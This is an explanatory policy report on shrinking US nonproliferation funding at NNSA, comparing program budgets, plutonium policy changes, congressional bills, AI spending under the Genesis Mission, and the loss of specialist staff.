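Much of nonproliferation consists of moving, guarding and inspecting things. By the end of 2025, NNSA had eliminated 389 of the 436 US blood irradiators containing cesium, which someone could use in a dirty bomb. It has until the end of 2027 to eliminate the other 47. AI might help plan the work, but people still have to remove each machine and take its radioactive material somewhere safe. People also have to remove and secure highly enriched uranium.

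Guarding a site also requires people who can respond to an alarm. For FY2027 the Department of Energy plans 15 exercises with state and local police and 15 workshops on responding to thefts of radioactive material.

Most seizures of smuggled material result from targeted operations and police investigations away from official border crossings, so NNSA gives foreign partners detectors and trains them to use the equipment and investigate what they find. It is adding machine learning to these systems to reduce costs and the burden on operators, but customs officers still have to know how to use the detectors, when to distrust them and whom to call.

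Office work is easier to automate. NNSA expects to do about 10,000 technical reviews of export license applications in FY2027, and the department is developing automation for some other nuclear export approvals. Language models could probably save many hours, as long as specialists still examined the unusual applications.

AI can also make plant inspections faster, though inspectors would still need permission to enter. *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections* argues that AI could help inspectors spot anomalies and leave them more time for work that needs a person. Better measurements would also save time. *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025) used detectors from six national laboratories to measure uranium samples of known enrichment, and compared machine learning with simpler ways of choosing which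 parts of the detector crystal to rely on, including random selection. The aim was to reduce the uncertainty in the enrichment figure, which the IAEA compares with the plant operator's declaration. Because random error is inversely proportional to the square root of measuring time, an algorithm that cut it by 10 percent would let an inspector reach the same precision in about 19 percent less time.

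## What has happened to the nonproliferation budget?

The nonproliferation account has shrunk slowly since FY2024. The president's FY2027 request would keep its total almost level but cut the programs that secure and remove dangerous material, and give most of the savings to counterterrorism and emergency response. Congress had not settled the FY2027 amount by the start of December 2026. The only appropriations figure from a House committee is lower than the president's request.

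### The account since FY2023

| Fiscal year | Status | Amount ($ million) | In FY2027 dollars ($ million) | Share of NNSA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Enacted | 2,490 | 2,750 | 11.2% |
| 2024 | Enacted | 2,581 | 2,780 | 10.7% |
| 2025 | Enacted | 2,396 | 2,520 | 9.9% |
| 2026 | Enacted | 2,367 | 2,430 | 9.3% |
| 2027 | Requested | 2,390 | 2,390 | 7.3% |

The figures from FY2025 onward come from the Department of Energy, and the two earlier ones come from those years' appropriations acts. The rough inflation adjustment assumes that prices rise 2.5 percent a year, which makes the FY2027 request worth 13 percent less than the FY2023 appropriation. At 3 percent a year, it would be worth 15 percent less.

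The largest drop came in FY2025, when Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution instead of regular spending bills. Such a law mostly extends the previous year's amounts, but this one cut NNSA's nonproliferation account by $185 million and increased Weapons Activities by the same amount, leaving NNSA's total unchanged at $24,135 million.

The account has been nearly flat since then. The FY2027 request would increase it by 1 percent, but that is still about 1 percent less than the $2,416 million the programs had to work with in FY2026, when Congress had NNSA cover $49 million of its nonproliferation costs with money left over from earlier years. The request also includes $14.1 million for the pensions of former University of California employees at Los Alamos and Livermore, up from $0.5 million.

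The nonproliferation account's share of NNSA's budget falls mainly because the president requested 35 percent more for weapons. That percentage leaves out the $3.9 billion that Weapons Activities received from the separate 2025 law. If all of that money is counted in FY2026, the weapons increase is 13 percent, and the nonproliferation share falls from 8.1 to 7.3 percent. Williams (2026) used this broader measure in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, when he told a House subcommittee that NNSA's resources would rise 12 percent.

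The amounts for individual programs are more informative than nonproliferation's share of the budget, which can fall without any reduction in nonproliferation work. Diluting Norway's uranium, for example, costs the same however many warheads the United States builds.

### Which programs would lose money?

The table divides the account into its main programs, using the Department of Energy's figures. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

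| Program | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change from FY2026 | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor conversion and uranium supply | 143.2 | 143.2 | 117.8 | −25.4 | −18% |
| Nuclear material removal | 37.8 | 37.7 | 68.9 | +31.2 | +83% |
| Plutonium management | 147.0 | 147.0 | 79.0 | −68.0 | −46% |
| International nuclear security | 64.7 | 86.0 | 61.0 | −25.0 | −29% |
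| Radiological security | 246.0 | 258.0 | 193.1 | −64.9 | −25% |
| Nuclear smuggling detection | 181.3 | 181.3 | 136.5 | −44.9 | −25% |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | 227.0 | 212.0 | 214.5 | +2.5 | +1% |
| Research and development | 777.9 | 808.8 | 819.0 | +10.2 | +1% |
| Plutonium disposal construction | 40.0 | 10.0 | 0 | −10.0 | −100% |
| **All nonproliferation programs** | **1,865.0** | **1,884.0** | **1,689.9** | **−194.2** | **−10%** |
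| Counterterrorism and emergency response | 530.9 | 531.5 | 685.6 | +154.1 | +29% |

The first three rows make up Material Management and Minimization, which would lose 19 percent. (NNSA's budget overview lists the cut as 22 percent, but its own dollar figures work out to 19 percent.) The next three rows make up Global Material Security, which would lose $134.7 million, or 26 percent, more than any other program.

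The international branch of **Global Material Security** helps other countries protect nuclear sites against theft and sabotage, including by insiders, hackers and drones. In FY2027 its staff would concentrate on the most dangerous material, work more with groups of countries than with one at a time, and ask partners to pay more of the cost.

The radiological branch, which plans to eliminate the 700 unwanted sources, also helps hospitals and companies switch to machines that do not need radioactive material. For example, an X-ray device can replace a cesium irradiator for treating blood. The branch plans to eliminate or replace 70 devices in FY2027. It also wants to show at three US sites that electron beams can replace radioactive cobalt in jobs such as sterilizing medical products.

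The counter-smuggling branch supplies foreign partners with detectors and training. According to Williams, those partners have intercepted dozens of radioactive sources and hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material. For FY2027 the department plans to improve defenses in "a limited number of priority countries" in the Indo-Pacific, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, but does not list Europe.

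The department lists no projects it would cancel in these three branches, but its plans suggest fewer partner countries, less equipment per country and an earlier end to US maintenance. Some partners will manage well on their own, but others may let the detectors break down. NNSA would have to discover those failures through the exercises and visits it plans to keep paying for.

The **Material Management and Minimization** program has removed or confirmed the disposal of 7,347 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for several hundred weapons. It has also converted 111 research reactors and isotope plants to safer material or verified that they have shut down. Funding for removals would rise sharply because NNSA wants to collect uranium from several regions and buy casks, a mobile crane and other equipment to remove spent reactor fuel at short notice.

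Reactor conversion would lose funding, and part of the remaining money would go to a different purpose. NNSA plans to recover scrap uranium and turn it into as much as 1.5 metric tons of fuel material for new American reactors. The material is uranium enriched to somewhat below 20 percent, which is hard to use in a bomb. The department added money for this work to the same budget line, so the cut to the rest of the line is larger than the $25.4 million shown in the table.

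**Nonproliferation and Arms Control.** This program's budget fell 7 percent in FY2026 and would barely change under the FY2027 request. The part that supports international inspectors and arms control verification fell 13 percent in FY2026, from $118.1 million to $102.8 million, and would recover only $1.2 million in FY2027. The department also expects this part to help the International Atomic Energy Agency establish what is left of Iran's nuclear program after the US attacks. That is a large addition to its work, and its budget has not kept up with inflation.

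### Where the counterterrorism money would go

The largest dollar increase, $53.4 million, goes to the Nuclear Emergency Support Team. The team carried out 80 unclassified emergency operations in 2025 and helped secure the 2026 World Cup. It postponed some training in FY2026, and the department expects to restore "full response readiness" only in the middle of FY2027, so some of the increase will go toward regaining readiness the team had lost.

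Another $21.5 million would go to buildings and equipment, mainly a training and operations center in Albuquerque with rooms for classified work. Nuclear Threat Science, which leads NNSA's assessment of AI, would receive about a third of the total increase for all its work, including that assessment.

Counterterrorism and emergency response also reduce nuclear danger, and an administration could reasonably decide that they were underfunded, but they mostly deal with a threat after someone has obtained the material. Removing a radioactive source from a hospital basement permanently eliminates the risk from that source, while an emergency team has to stay ready every year. Williams told the House subcommittee that the idea of nonproliferation competing with nuclear deterrence "could not be further from the truth." That may be right as strategy, but the FY2027 request has less money for preventing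 theft and smuggling and more for warheads and emergency response.

### Is the cut to Global Material Security temporary?

The department attributes all three parts of the Global Material Security cut to the money Congress added to the president's FY2026 request, and says the FY2027 request is enough for "all planned priority work scope."

This is plausible as a partial explanation, because the account's money does not expire and the FY2026 funds arrived late. President Trump signed the appropriation on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). A program that receives its full budget in late January will do some of the work the following year.

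But most of the extra money only prevented cuts that the president had proposed. Congress gave smuggling detection the same amount in FY2026 as in FY2025. International nuclear security appears to have gained $21 million, but it had also used $20 million of older money in FY2025, so its funding was roughly level too. Only radiological security had a clear increase, of $12 million, or 5 percent.

Even averaged over FY2026 and FY2027, Global Material Security's funding would be below its FY2025 level. The FY2026 appropriation and FY2027 request total $915.9 million, or $458 million a year. That is 7 percent less than the program received in FY2025, or 11 percent less counting the $20 million from earlier years that it also used that year.

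The later years are harder to explain. If the FY2027 cut only reflected money carried over from FY2026, the request should go back up once that money was gone. The department instead projects the following amounts:

| Fiscal year | Global Material Security ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2026 (enacted) | 525.3 |
| 2027 (requested) | 390.6 |
| 2028 (projected) | 398.4 |
| 2029 (projected) | 406.4 |
| 2030 (projected) | 414.5 |
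| 2031 (projected) | 422.8 |

The program's funding would still be 20 percent below its FY2026 level in FY2031, or nearly 30 percent below after adjusting for inflation of 2.5 percent a year.

These projections deserve some skepticism, because Global Material Security grows by exactly 2 percent a year, as do most other lines in the account, which looks more like a formula than a considered plan. But the department departed from the formula where it expected FY2027 to be unusual. It attributed the reactor conversion cut, like the Global Material Security cut, to extra money in FY2026, and it projects an 11 percent increase for reactor conversion in FY2028. It also projects a 28 percent drop that year for nuclear material removal, which has unusually large purchases in FY2027. The department made no such adjustment for Global Material Security, so that cut looks permanent.

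Some permanent reduction may be justified. Spending to eliminate cesium blood irradiators should end after the 2027 deadline. Detection equipment for police operations typically costs a fifth as much as the large radiation monitors that NNSA used to install at border crossings. Partner countries can also pay more, which the department lists elsewhere in the same document as one of several measures behind the request. These reasons support a smaller program better than the carryover does, but the department does not estimate how much any of them would save.

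### What happened to the plutonium money?

The cut to plutonium management is mostly a transfer. The ARIES facility at Los Alamos takes apart surplus pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, and converts the metal into a form suitable for disposal. In FY2027 NNSA will move ARIES to the weapons program to support producing new pits. Los Alamos's share of the plutonium management budget would fall from $57.6 million to $75,000, which accounts for about 85 percent of the $68.0 million cut.

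Most of the rest of the cut comes from a policy change. Until 2025 the government planned to dilute surplus weapons plutonium with other material and bury it. Executive Order 14302, which Trump signed in May 2025, halted that work except where the department is legally required to remove plutonium from South Carolina. The department has since identified 19.7 metric tons of surplus plutonium that companies could use as reactor fuel. NNSA also wants to reclassify some surplus pits and other weapons-grade plutonium as necessary for defense.

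The order also ended the construction project for plutonium disposal at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The project had received $10 million in FY2026. NNSA is transferring the project's equipment, including the sealed glove boxes in which workers handle plutonium, to the pit factory it is building at the same site.

Without ARIES and the construction project, the nonproliferation programs would lose about $127 million instead of $194 million, or 7 percent instead of 10. That is a fairer measure of how much other nonproliferation work would shrink, and the cut to Global Material Security alone is more than $127 million. The plutonium changes are still more than bookkeeping, because buildings, equipment and specialists that NNSA paid for to get rid of weapons plutonium will now help make weapons.

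None of the official explanations for these cuts mentions AI.

### What Congress did with the requests

The final FY2026 law kept Global Material Security at or above its FY2025 level, although the president had requested less for all three of the program's branches. The nonproliferation account as a whole still fell by 1 percent, mostly because of the $49 million in leftover money.

Nonproliferation received less attention than plutonium pits in the hearings on the FY2027 request. The Congressional Research Service lists the main subjects of five hearings between April 15 and May 13, 2026. At all five, members asked about the cost of pits or the strategy for making them. The list includes the cuts to nonproliferation and its staff only once, at the Senate energy and water appropriations subcommittee's hearing on April 29. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee also asked about nonproliferation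 research on May 13, and several hearings covered NNSA's possible role in ending Iran's nuclear program.

The committees then took different positions on how much NNSA should get. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | House Armed Services | Senate Armed Services | House Appropriations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation account | 2,367 | 2,390 | 2,390 | 2,390 | 2,085 |
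| Weapons Activities | 20,378 | 27,441 | 27,586 | 27,016 | 22,069 |
| NNSA total | 25,404 | 32,802 | 32,797 | 32,311 | 27,072 |

The two armed services committees approved their authorization bills in June, and both accepted the president's total for nonproliferation. Both bills would also let NNSA pay the full cost of replacing a blood irradiator. That should help persuade the remaining owners to give theirs up, but each replacement would use more of a smaller budget.

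The House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $305 million less for nonproliferation than the president requested and $282 million less than Congress enacted for FY2026, a cut of 12 percent. The committee also rejected most of the president's increase for weapons, citing limited resources and $2.6 billion that the weapons program had not yet committed to contracts. Weapons Activities would still grow by 8 percent. The committee passed the bill 34 to 25, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds*.

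The committee said it wanted to "reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States" and focus Global Material Security on its most valuable work. This explanation is more candid than the department's because it presents the reduction as a lasting change in policy. But a foreign government may care less than the US government does about a radioactive source that a smuggler could carry to the United States, so it may spend less on guarding it than would serve American interests.

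Democrats objected before the committee voted. The office of Rep. Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrat on the House energy and water appropriations subcommittee, warned in *Republican Energy and Water Development Funding Bill Increases Costs, Weakens National Security* (2026) that the bill would leave Americans more vulnerable to nuclear threats.

Restoring nonproliferation funding is difficult partly because it comes from the same limited sum as funding for warheads. The FY2026 energy and water law contained $34.2 billion for defense, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2026*, and NNSA received about three-quarters of it. To restore $135 million to Global Material Security within such a limit, legislators have to take it from warheads, naval reactors, the cleanup of old weapons sites or some other defense program.

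### Where the FY2027 bills stand

Senate appropriators took much longer than their House counterparts. They were still stuck in late July (Picon, 2026, *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*), and FY2027 began on October 1 without a full-year energy and water law. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its draft energy and water bill on November 12. The House and Senate still have to agree on a single version by December 11, when current funding runs out (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

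If they miss it, Congress can pass another temporary extension. Such laws usually let agencies keep spending at about the previous year's rate, which for now would give Global Material Security more money than either the president's request or the House bill. The emergency team and Nuclear Threat Science would have to wait for most of their increases. A full-year extension would be riskier for nonproliferation, because Congress can write exceptions into it, as it did when it moved $185 million to weapons in FY2025.

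## Did the money for AI come out of nonproliferation?

Very little of the money for AI seems to have come out of nonproliferation. The Genesis Mission has drawn mainly on the Energy Department's science and energy budgets, and a 2025 law gave NNSA's weapons program new money for AI. The nonproliferation account also pays for some AI, but that spending has hardly grown. Nuclear physicists, who depend on the Office of Science, have more reason to say they lost money to AI.

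### Where the Genesis money came from

Officials have announced four large sums for the mission or for AI work connected with it.

| Sum | Announced | What it is | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320 million | December 2025 | Awards for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories | Mainly existing budgets |
| $293 million | March 2026 | Competition for research projects | Office of Science and five other offices outside NNSA |
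| $1.2 billion | April 2026 | FY2027 request for a new Office of AI and Quantum | Money Congress had provided for hydrogen projects |
| $5 billion | July 2026 | Pledges from about 15 federal agencies | The agencies' own budgets |

Adding them up would be a mistake, because they mix awards, an invitation to apply, a request and a set of promises.

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the December awards included $30 million for Argonne to lead a consortium on scientific AI models. Another $40 million went to the American Science Cloud, which is supposed to connect the laboratories' data, models and computers. The department announced the awards less than three weeks after Trump signed the Genesis order, so it must have been preparing much of this work already.

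*DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (Nuclear News, 2026) put the March competition at $293 million. That competition led to the 278 projects selected in July. AIP reported that the largest, on nuclear energy, received about a fifth of the money. The Department of Energy listed the sponsors as the Office of Science and the offices for critical minerals, environmental cleanup, nuclear energy, electricity, and fossil and geothermal energy. NNSA was not a sponsor, but its laboratories could still compete, so the competition may have brought the weapons laboratories some civilian money.

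At most a quarter of the combined $613 million for the December awards and the March competition can be new money. The 2025 reconciliation law, which Congress passed outside the regular spending bills, provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for NNSA, according to IFP. Even if all $150 million went to the awards and the competition, the other $463 million came from elsewhere. IFP traces most of the funding to regular appropriations, including efforts the Office of Science was already paying for, and to the laboratories' internal research funds, but does not give the amount from each.

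Much of the apparent growth in AI work is relabeling. IFP found that the 26 Genesis challenges draw largely on projects the laboratories already had. The challenge on cheaper nuclear energy, for example, builds on Idaho National Laboratory's computer models of reactors. Renaming an existing project takes no money from other research, so the Genesis totals exaggerate both the growth of AI and the damage to other work.

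The internal funds could include some nonproliferation money, because laboratories add their research charge to nonproliferation projects, as they do to nearly everything else. At the Los Alamos rate, the entire FY2026 nonproliferation account would contribute about $124 million if all of it went to laboratories. Only part of it does, and the contribution would have to cover research on all subjects. The laboratories were collecting this charge long before Genesis. If they now spend more of it on AI, other internal research gets less, but the nonproliferation programs pay no more than before unless the rate goes up.

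The $1.2 billion is still a request, and both chambers have rejected it, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Senate's draft bill would instead set a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three Energy Department offices in FY2027. A ceiling limits how much the offices may spend on the mission but does not necessarily give them extra money.

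The $5 billion pledge is even less firm. AIP reported that the Defense Department was on track to commit more than $200 million in FY2026 funds and more than $1.3 billion in FY2027 funds. NASA expected to contribute over $100 million over several years. Congress had not yet appropriated the FY2027 money when the agencies made these promises. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser acknowledged on the day of the announcement that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. Agencies with shrinking research budgets can give more to Genesis only by spending less on something else or by counting work they already do.

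### How much does NNSA spend on AI?

The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* brings together the AI spending of every office. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Office or account | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation account | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| Weapons Activities | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| Naval Reactors | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
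| Office of Science | 274.0 | 372.7 | 370.4 |
| Office of AI and Quantum | – | – | 1,200.0 |
| All other offices | 319.4 | 233.6 | 174.0 |
| **Total** | **769.0** | **888.9** | **1,969.0** |

The totals include purchases of commercial AI tools as well as research. They exclude one research agency, ARPA-E, after FY2025 because the department had not yet decided how much the agency would spend on AI in later years. Classifying spending as AI is also partly a matter of judgment, and an office has some reason to classify more of its spending that way when the president wants more AI.

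The department's AI spending grows in the FY2027 request only because of the new office. Without it, spending would fall by 13 percent, from $888.9 million to $769.0 million. That is odd, since the department says it will put the president's AI order into operation that year, and it helps explain why Darío Gil, who runs the mission, spends so much time in Congress.

Within NNSA, the weapons program spends the most on AI. The Department of Energy assigned the $115 million from the 2025 law to Advanced Simulation and Computing, the program that maintains the warhead simulation codes and buys the computers to run them. The program's regular budget would rise from $866.0 million in FY2026 to $909.8 million in FY2027, but if the $115 million counts as FY2026 money, its total resources would fall by 7 percent. Livermore's share would also fall, from $297.4 million in FY2025 to $233.3 million in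 the FY2027 request, according to the Department of Energy.

The weapons program's AI spending nearly doubled in FY2026 and would fall by about a quarter in FY2027. A one-time payment of $115 million from the 2025 law could explain the rise and fall, but the department does not say whether its FY2026 figure includes any of that money. If it includes none, the weapons program had as much as $335 million for AI that year. The FY2027 money would pay for the second year of pilot projects called AI for Nuclear Security. NNSA plans to make the pilot tools more robust, check that they work, and put several into early production use.

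Even the higher figure is small next to the rest of the weapons budget. AI is 0.6 percent of the FY2027 weapons request. The request for AI falls by $58 million while the request for weapons rises by $7.1 billion, so AI is not driving the growth in weapons spending. Some of the weapons program's computing also helps nonproliferation, since the simulation program supports nuclear forensics and emergency response.

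### The nuclear physicists' complaint

The best-documented dispute over whether AI is displacing other work is in the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Scientists began to worry in November 2025, when the department set up separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum computing. A former senior manager told Cho that the new offices might be a "performative" gesture but that "the marginalization of the Office of Science is real."

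In March 2026 the Office of Science announced that it would merge its nuclear physics and particle physics programs. All the physicists interviewed for *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (Cho, 2026) expected their programs to lose money to Genesis. One of them, Young-Kee Kim of the University of Chicago, thought the merger was also partly because the department had lost too many staff to keep its old structure.

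At about the same time, nuclear physicists learned that most of their research budgets would probably shrink by a third in FY2026, according to the petition *Support for research in nuclear physics*. Congress had not cut the program, and the petitioners described its total funding as strong. They attributed the expected reductions to Congress having asked the department to prioritize running nuclear physics facilities, such as particle accelerators, without providing dedicated money for Genesis.

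*The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* (Almeida, 2026) gives more precise figures. Almeida claims that research funding in nuclear physics fell by 18 percent to about $196 million, and that Genesis would take another 10 percent from each Office of Science program. He writes for Granted, a company that sells help with grant applications, and gives no source for either claim. Together, the two cuts would leave no money to renew the roughly one-third of ordinary grants that expire in FY2026.

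Two presentations by Sharon Stephenson, the official in charge of physics research, support the $196 million figure. In May she told scientists that nuclear physics had $866.1 million in FY2026 and that research would receive 23 percent of it (Stephenson 2026, *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report*). That comes to $199 million. In June she gave the share as 24 percent, or $208 million (Stephenson 2026, *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report*). Neither presentation confirms the 18 percent cut, which would mean that research had received about $239 million the year before.

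The claim that Genesis would take a tenth of every program is harder to accept, at least if it refers to whole budgets. The Office of Science had $8.24 billion in FY2026, so a tenth would be $824 million. That is more than twice the office's AI spending and more than the December awards and the March competition combined. A tenth of research funding is more plausible. AI spending in nuclear physics rose from $20.0 million to $33.9 million in FY2026, and the $13.9 million increase is about 7 percent of $196 million.

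If Almeida's 18 percent is right, research lost about $43 million in FY2026, and the growth in AI could account for about a third of that. If the $196 million also covers the AI projects, other research lost about $57 million and AI accounts for about a quarter. Most of the rest of the money probably went to running the facilities, as the petitioners suspected. AI therefore seems to have contributed to the nuclear physicists' losses without being the main cause.

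Other scientists have similar worries. In April the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) warned that applicants for Office of Science grants would face stiffer competition because of Genesis.

### Is Gil right that nobody diverted research money?

According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, November 20, 2026), Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis." In an interview published three days later, he told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having."

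Whether Gil is right depends on what "diverting" means. Congress funds the Office of Science through broad programs like nuclear physics and leaves the department some choice over which projects to fund, so money spent on an AI project in nuclear physics is still spent on nuclear physics. If Gil means that nobody took money from the purpose for which Congress provided it, the budget figures are consistent with his claim.

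Congress kept the office's total budget roughly level in FY2026, while its AI spending rose by $98.7 million, or 36 percent. That increase has to come from other work.

Gil's best defense against this is that the office may have relabeled existing projects as AI. That could raise the AI total by $98.7 million without any scientist losing a grant. Some relabeling surely happened, since many Genesis challenges came from existing projects. But the physicists' petition describes real cuts to research, and relabeling is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Gil is probably right about the legal purpose of the money but wrong about its effect on at least some researchers. The department could settle the matter by publishing a list of the FY2026 projects it counted as AI, with the year each one began.

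The FY2027 request departs from that pattern. The White House wanted $1.2 billion for the new AI office, and the money would come from the old hydrogen appropriation, which the Office of Science never had. The Department of Energy also asked for $1.1 billion less for the Office of Science, but that cut would not fund the AI office, despite the similar amounts. The Office of Science's own AI spending would also fall slightly.

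The deepest cut would be to biological and environmental research, which Zhang reported would lose 54 percent because the White House wants to stop paying for climate research. AI spending in that division would fall by only 3 percent. AI is therefore better protected than the work around it, but the administration would probably want to cut climate research even if it had no interest in AI.

### Did nonproliferation lose money in the same way?

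The department could not simply have moved nonproliferation money to the Office of Science, because the law allows transfers only among national security accounts. Within NNSA, money for AI could still have come out of nonproliferation, either inside the nonproliferation account or through competition with the weapons program.

The first budget line to check is Nuclear Threat Science, which would rise by $52.1 million in FY2027. Even if the whole increase went to AI evaluation, it would account for at most 26 percent (52.1 / 197) of the $197 million that the two programs that secure and remove dangerous material would lose. Part of that $197 million reflects the ARIES plutonium operation moving to the weapons program. Without ARIES, the cut is about $139 million, and AI's largest possible share rises to 37 percent.

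The real share must be much smaller. The department's AI figure for the nonproliferation account covers research on detecting weapons programs as well as Nuclear Threat Science's assessments of AI. That figure rises by only $0.9 million in the FY2027 request, about half of 1 percent of the $197 million. Nuclear Threat Science could spend $10 million more on AI only if other parts of the account spent about $9 million less on it. If the department's figures are even roughly right, AI evaluation did not cause these cuts. Most of the savings would go to other counterterrorism and emergency work.

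Weapons production explains nonproliferation's loss of funding better than AI does. In FY2025, Congress moved $185 million directly from nonproliferation to Weapons Activities, months before the Genesis Mission began. The weapons program spent a total of $118.3 million on AI that year, so AI cannot have absorbed all of the transfer and probably absorbed very little.

The pressure from weapons production is also growing. NNSA requested an extra $2.3 billion for plutonium work in FY2027, nearly 12 times the cut to the two material-security programs. It aims to be able to make 80 plutonium pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. A House defense bill would require 180 a year by 2050, according to Legis1. Losing ARIES to the weapons program is a small but clear example of how this pressure affects nonproliferation.

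But the weapons budget did not force the president to propose the other cuts. He asked for $7.4 billion more for NNSA as a whole in FY2027, and he could have spared both material-security programs within the same total by raising the weapons budget by 34 percent instead of 35. The cuts therefore reflect the administration's decision that nonproliferation matters less, rather than a shortage of money.

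Changes in policy explain that decision better than AI does. Apart from ARIES, most of the plutonium cut comes from Trump's halt to diluting and burying surplus plutonium. Global Material Security would bear more than two-thirds of the combined cut to material security, and the administration and House appropriators want its foreign partners to do more for themselves. Its work abroad resembles foreign aid, although the purpose is partly to protect Americans. The policy explanation is weaker for the program's domestic work, such as removing radioactive sources from US hospitals.

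The House Appropriations Committee's FY2027 bill is evidence against the idea that the money for AI came out of nonproliferation. The committee left out the $1.2 billion AI office and about three-quarters of the president's proposed increase for weapons, which should have left more for nonproliferation if AI had been taking its money. Instead, the committee cut nonproliferation more deeply than the president had proposed. The bill fits better with the explanation that weapons spending displaced nonproliferation, because the weapons program's increase would still be larger than the increase in NNSA's total budget.

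The Department of Energy projects that both the nonproliferation and weapons accounts will grow by about 2 percent a year from FY2028 through FY2031. Nonproliferation would reach $2.6 billion in FY2031 and weapons $29.7 billion, leaving the ratio between them almost the same as in the FY2027 request.

### What would prove that AI was responsible?

The department's explanations for the nonproliferation cuts include no notice to Congress moving money from a nonproliferation program to an AI project, and no official giving AI as the reason for a cut. Either would be the most convincing evidence that the money went to AI. Nuclear forensics lost money to other nonproliferation research, but AI spending across the whole account rose by only $0.9 million, so AI projects probably didn't receive much of it.

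A sharp rise in AI spending within a level budget would be weaker but still useful evidence. The Office of Science budget fits that pattern for FY2026. The nonproliferation account does not, because its AI spending rose by only $3.6 million that year. The timing of a drop in the account could also be evidence, but its largest recent drop came before Genesis, and that money went to weapons.

Records from individual projects could still change this conclusion, because computer time and specialists' hours can shift to AI without affecting any budget total. The department could make such shifts easier to find by reporting how much of the $52.4 million it requested for AI in the nonproliferation account each program would spend, and how many hours of specialists' time each expects to use.

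## What has happened to the experts?

The Energy Department lost 3,050 federal employees in 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request*. The best-documented cuts came before the Genesis Mission began that November, and the official reasons for them were unrelated to AI. Most of the people who can judge a bomb design work for the laboratories' contractors, which the department exempted from the cuts. These specialists were already scarce, and testing AI models adds to their workload. Nobody has published how many of them now test models.

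### Why are they so hard to replace?

New employees in the most sensitive jobs need a Q clearance, the Energy Department's permission to see nuclear weapons secrets. Most applicants must be US citizens. They go through interviews and checks of their physical and mental fitness, and repeat some of these for as long as they hold the clearance. Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA under President Biden, told Fortune (2025) that clearance and training for the agency's jobs can take 18 months or longer.

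Even someone with an advanced degree may need a decade to qualify fully as a weapons engineer, Los Alamos officials have said, according to Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* (2025). No university teaches the subject, so newcomers learn it from experienced colleagues, and knowledge can disappear when they leave. In the early 2000s, one warhead program ran late and $69 million over budget because NNSA had forgotten how to make a classified material.

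Nonproliferation has the same problem, with few centrifuge specialists left. Someone who has run centrifuges has a better idea of what a secret enrichment plant would need and what traces it would leave. NNSA created the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program to rebuild this experience. The program gives laboratory staff places to practice enriching uranium, converting it from one chemical form to another, making uranium parts and processing plutonium. The Department of Energy also plans a pilot project to record what the remaining conversion specialists know "before the permanent loss of critical expertise."

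The program's budget rose 30 percent in FY2026. Under the FY2027 request, Oak Ridge would receive $67.3 million, more than a third of the program's total. The department attributes the whole increase in that request to the computer upgrade at Oak Ridge, so none of it would directly fund training.

Someone who tests an AI model for nuclear risk needs this kind of knowledge and some skill at questioning the model. A weapons physicist could probably learn to question a chatbot in weeks, but an AI engineer would need years to learn to judge a weapon design. The shortage is therefore of nuclear experts, and hiring more AI engineers would do little to relieve it.

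### What did NNSA lose?

Long before 2025, NNSA had trouble hiring the federal officials who supervise its contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2024 that NNSA had not assessed which of its recruiting events produced the most candidates. NNSA still hired a record number of people that year, and its federal staff reached about 2,000. An internal study, which may have overstated the need, found that NNSA needed around 700 more.

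On February 13, 2025, NNSA began firing employees who were on probation because they were new or recently promoted. News organizations reported more than 300 dismissals. Eight days later, NNSA (2025) told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it had issued 177 termination notices and withdrawn 150 of them. The higher figure may come from a list of about 300 probationary employees that NNSA received in January.

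The other 27 people lost their jobs. Most of the positions NNSA listed for them were administrative, such as budget analyst and public affairs specialist, and none were in its nonproliferation or counterterrorism offices. NNSA attributed the cuts to the administration's commitment to shrink the government and reduce waste.

Resignations probably did more damage. By February 20, 153 employees had asked to join the government's deferred resignation program, which let people stop working but stay on the payroll for some months. NNSA had exempted 503 jobs from the program because it needed to keep the people in them. The exemptions covered the agents who transport warheads, some Naval Reactors staff and seven leaders of the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, but nobody in the nonproliferation programs. According to Press Enterprise, more than 130 people eventually left through the program, including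 the director of the uranium enrichment program. An NNSA employee told the newspaper that many of those who left were among the agency's best, since they could most easily find other work.

A hiring freeze then kept NNSA from taking on that year's graduating fellows. Nearly two-thirds of the fellowship's alumni have gone into nuclear work, so the freeze cut off one of the agency's main sources of young specialists.

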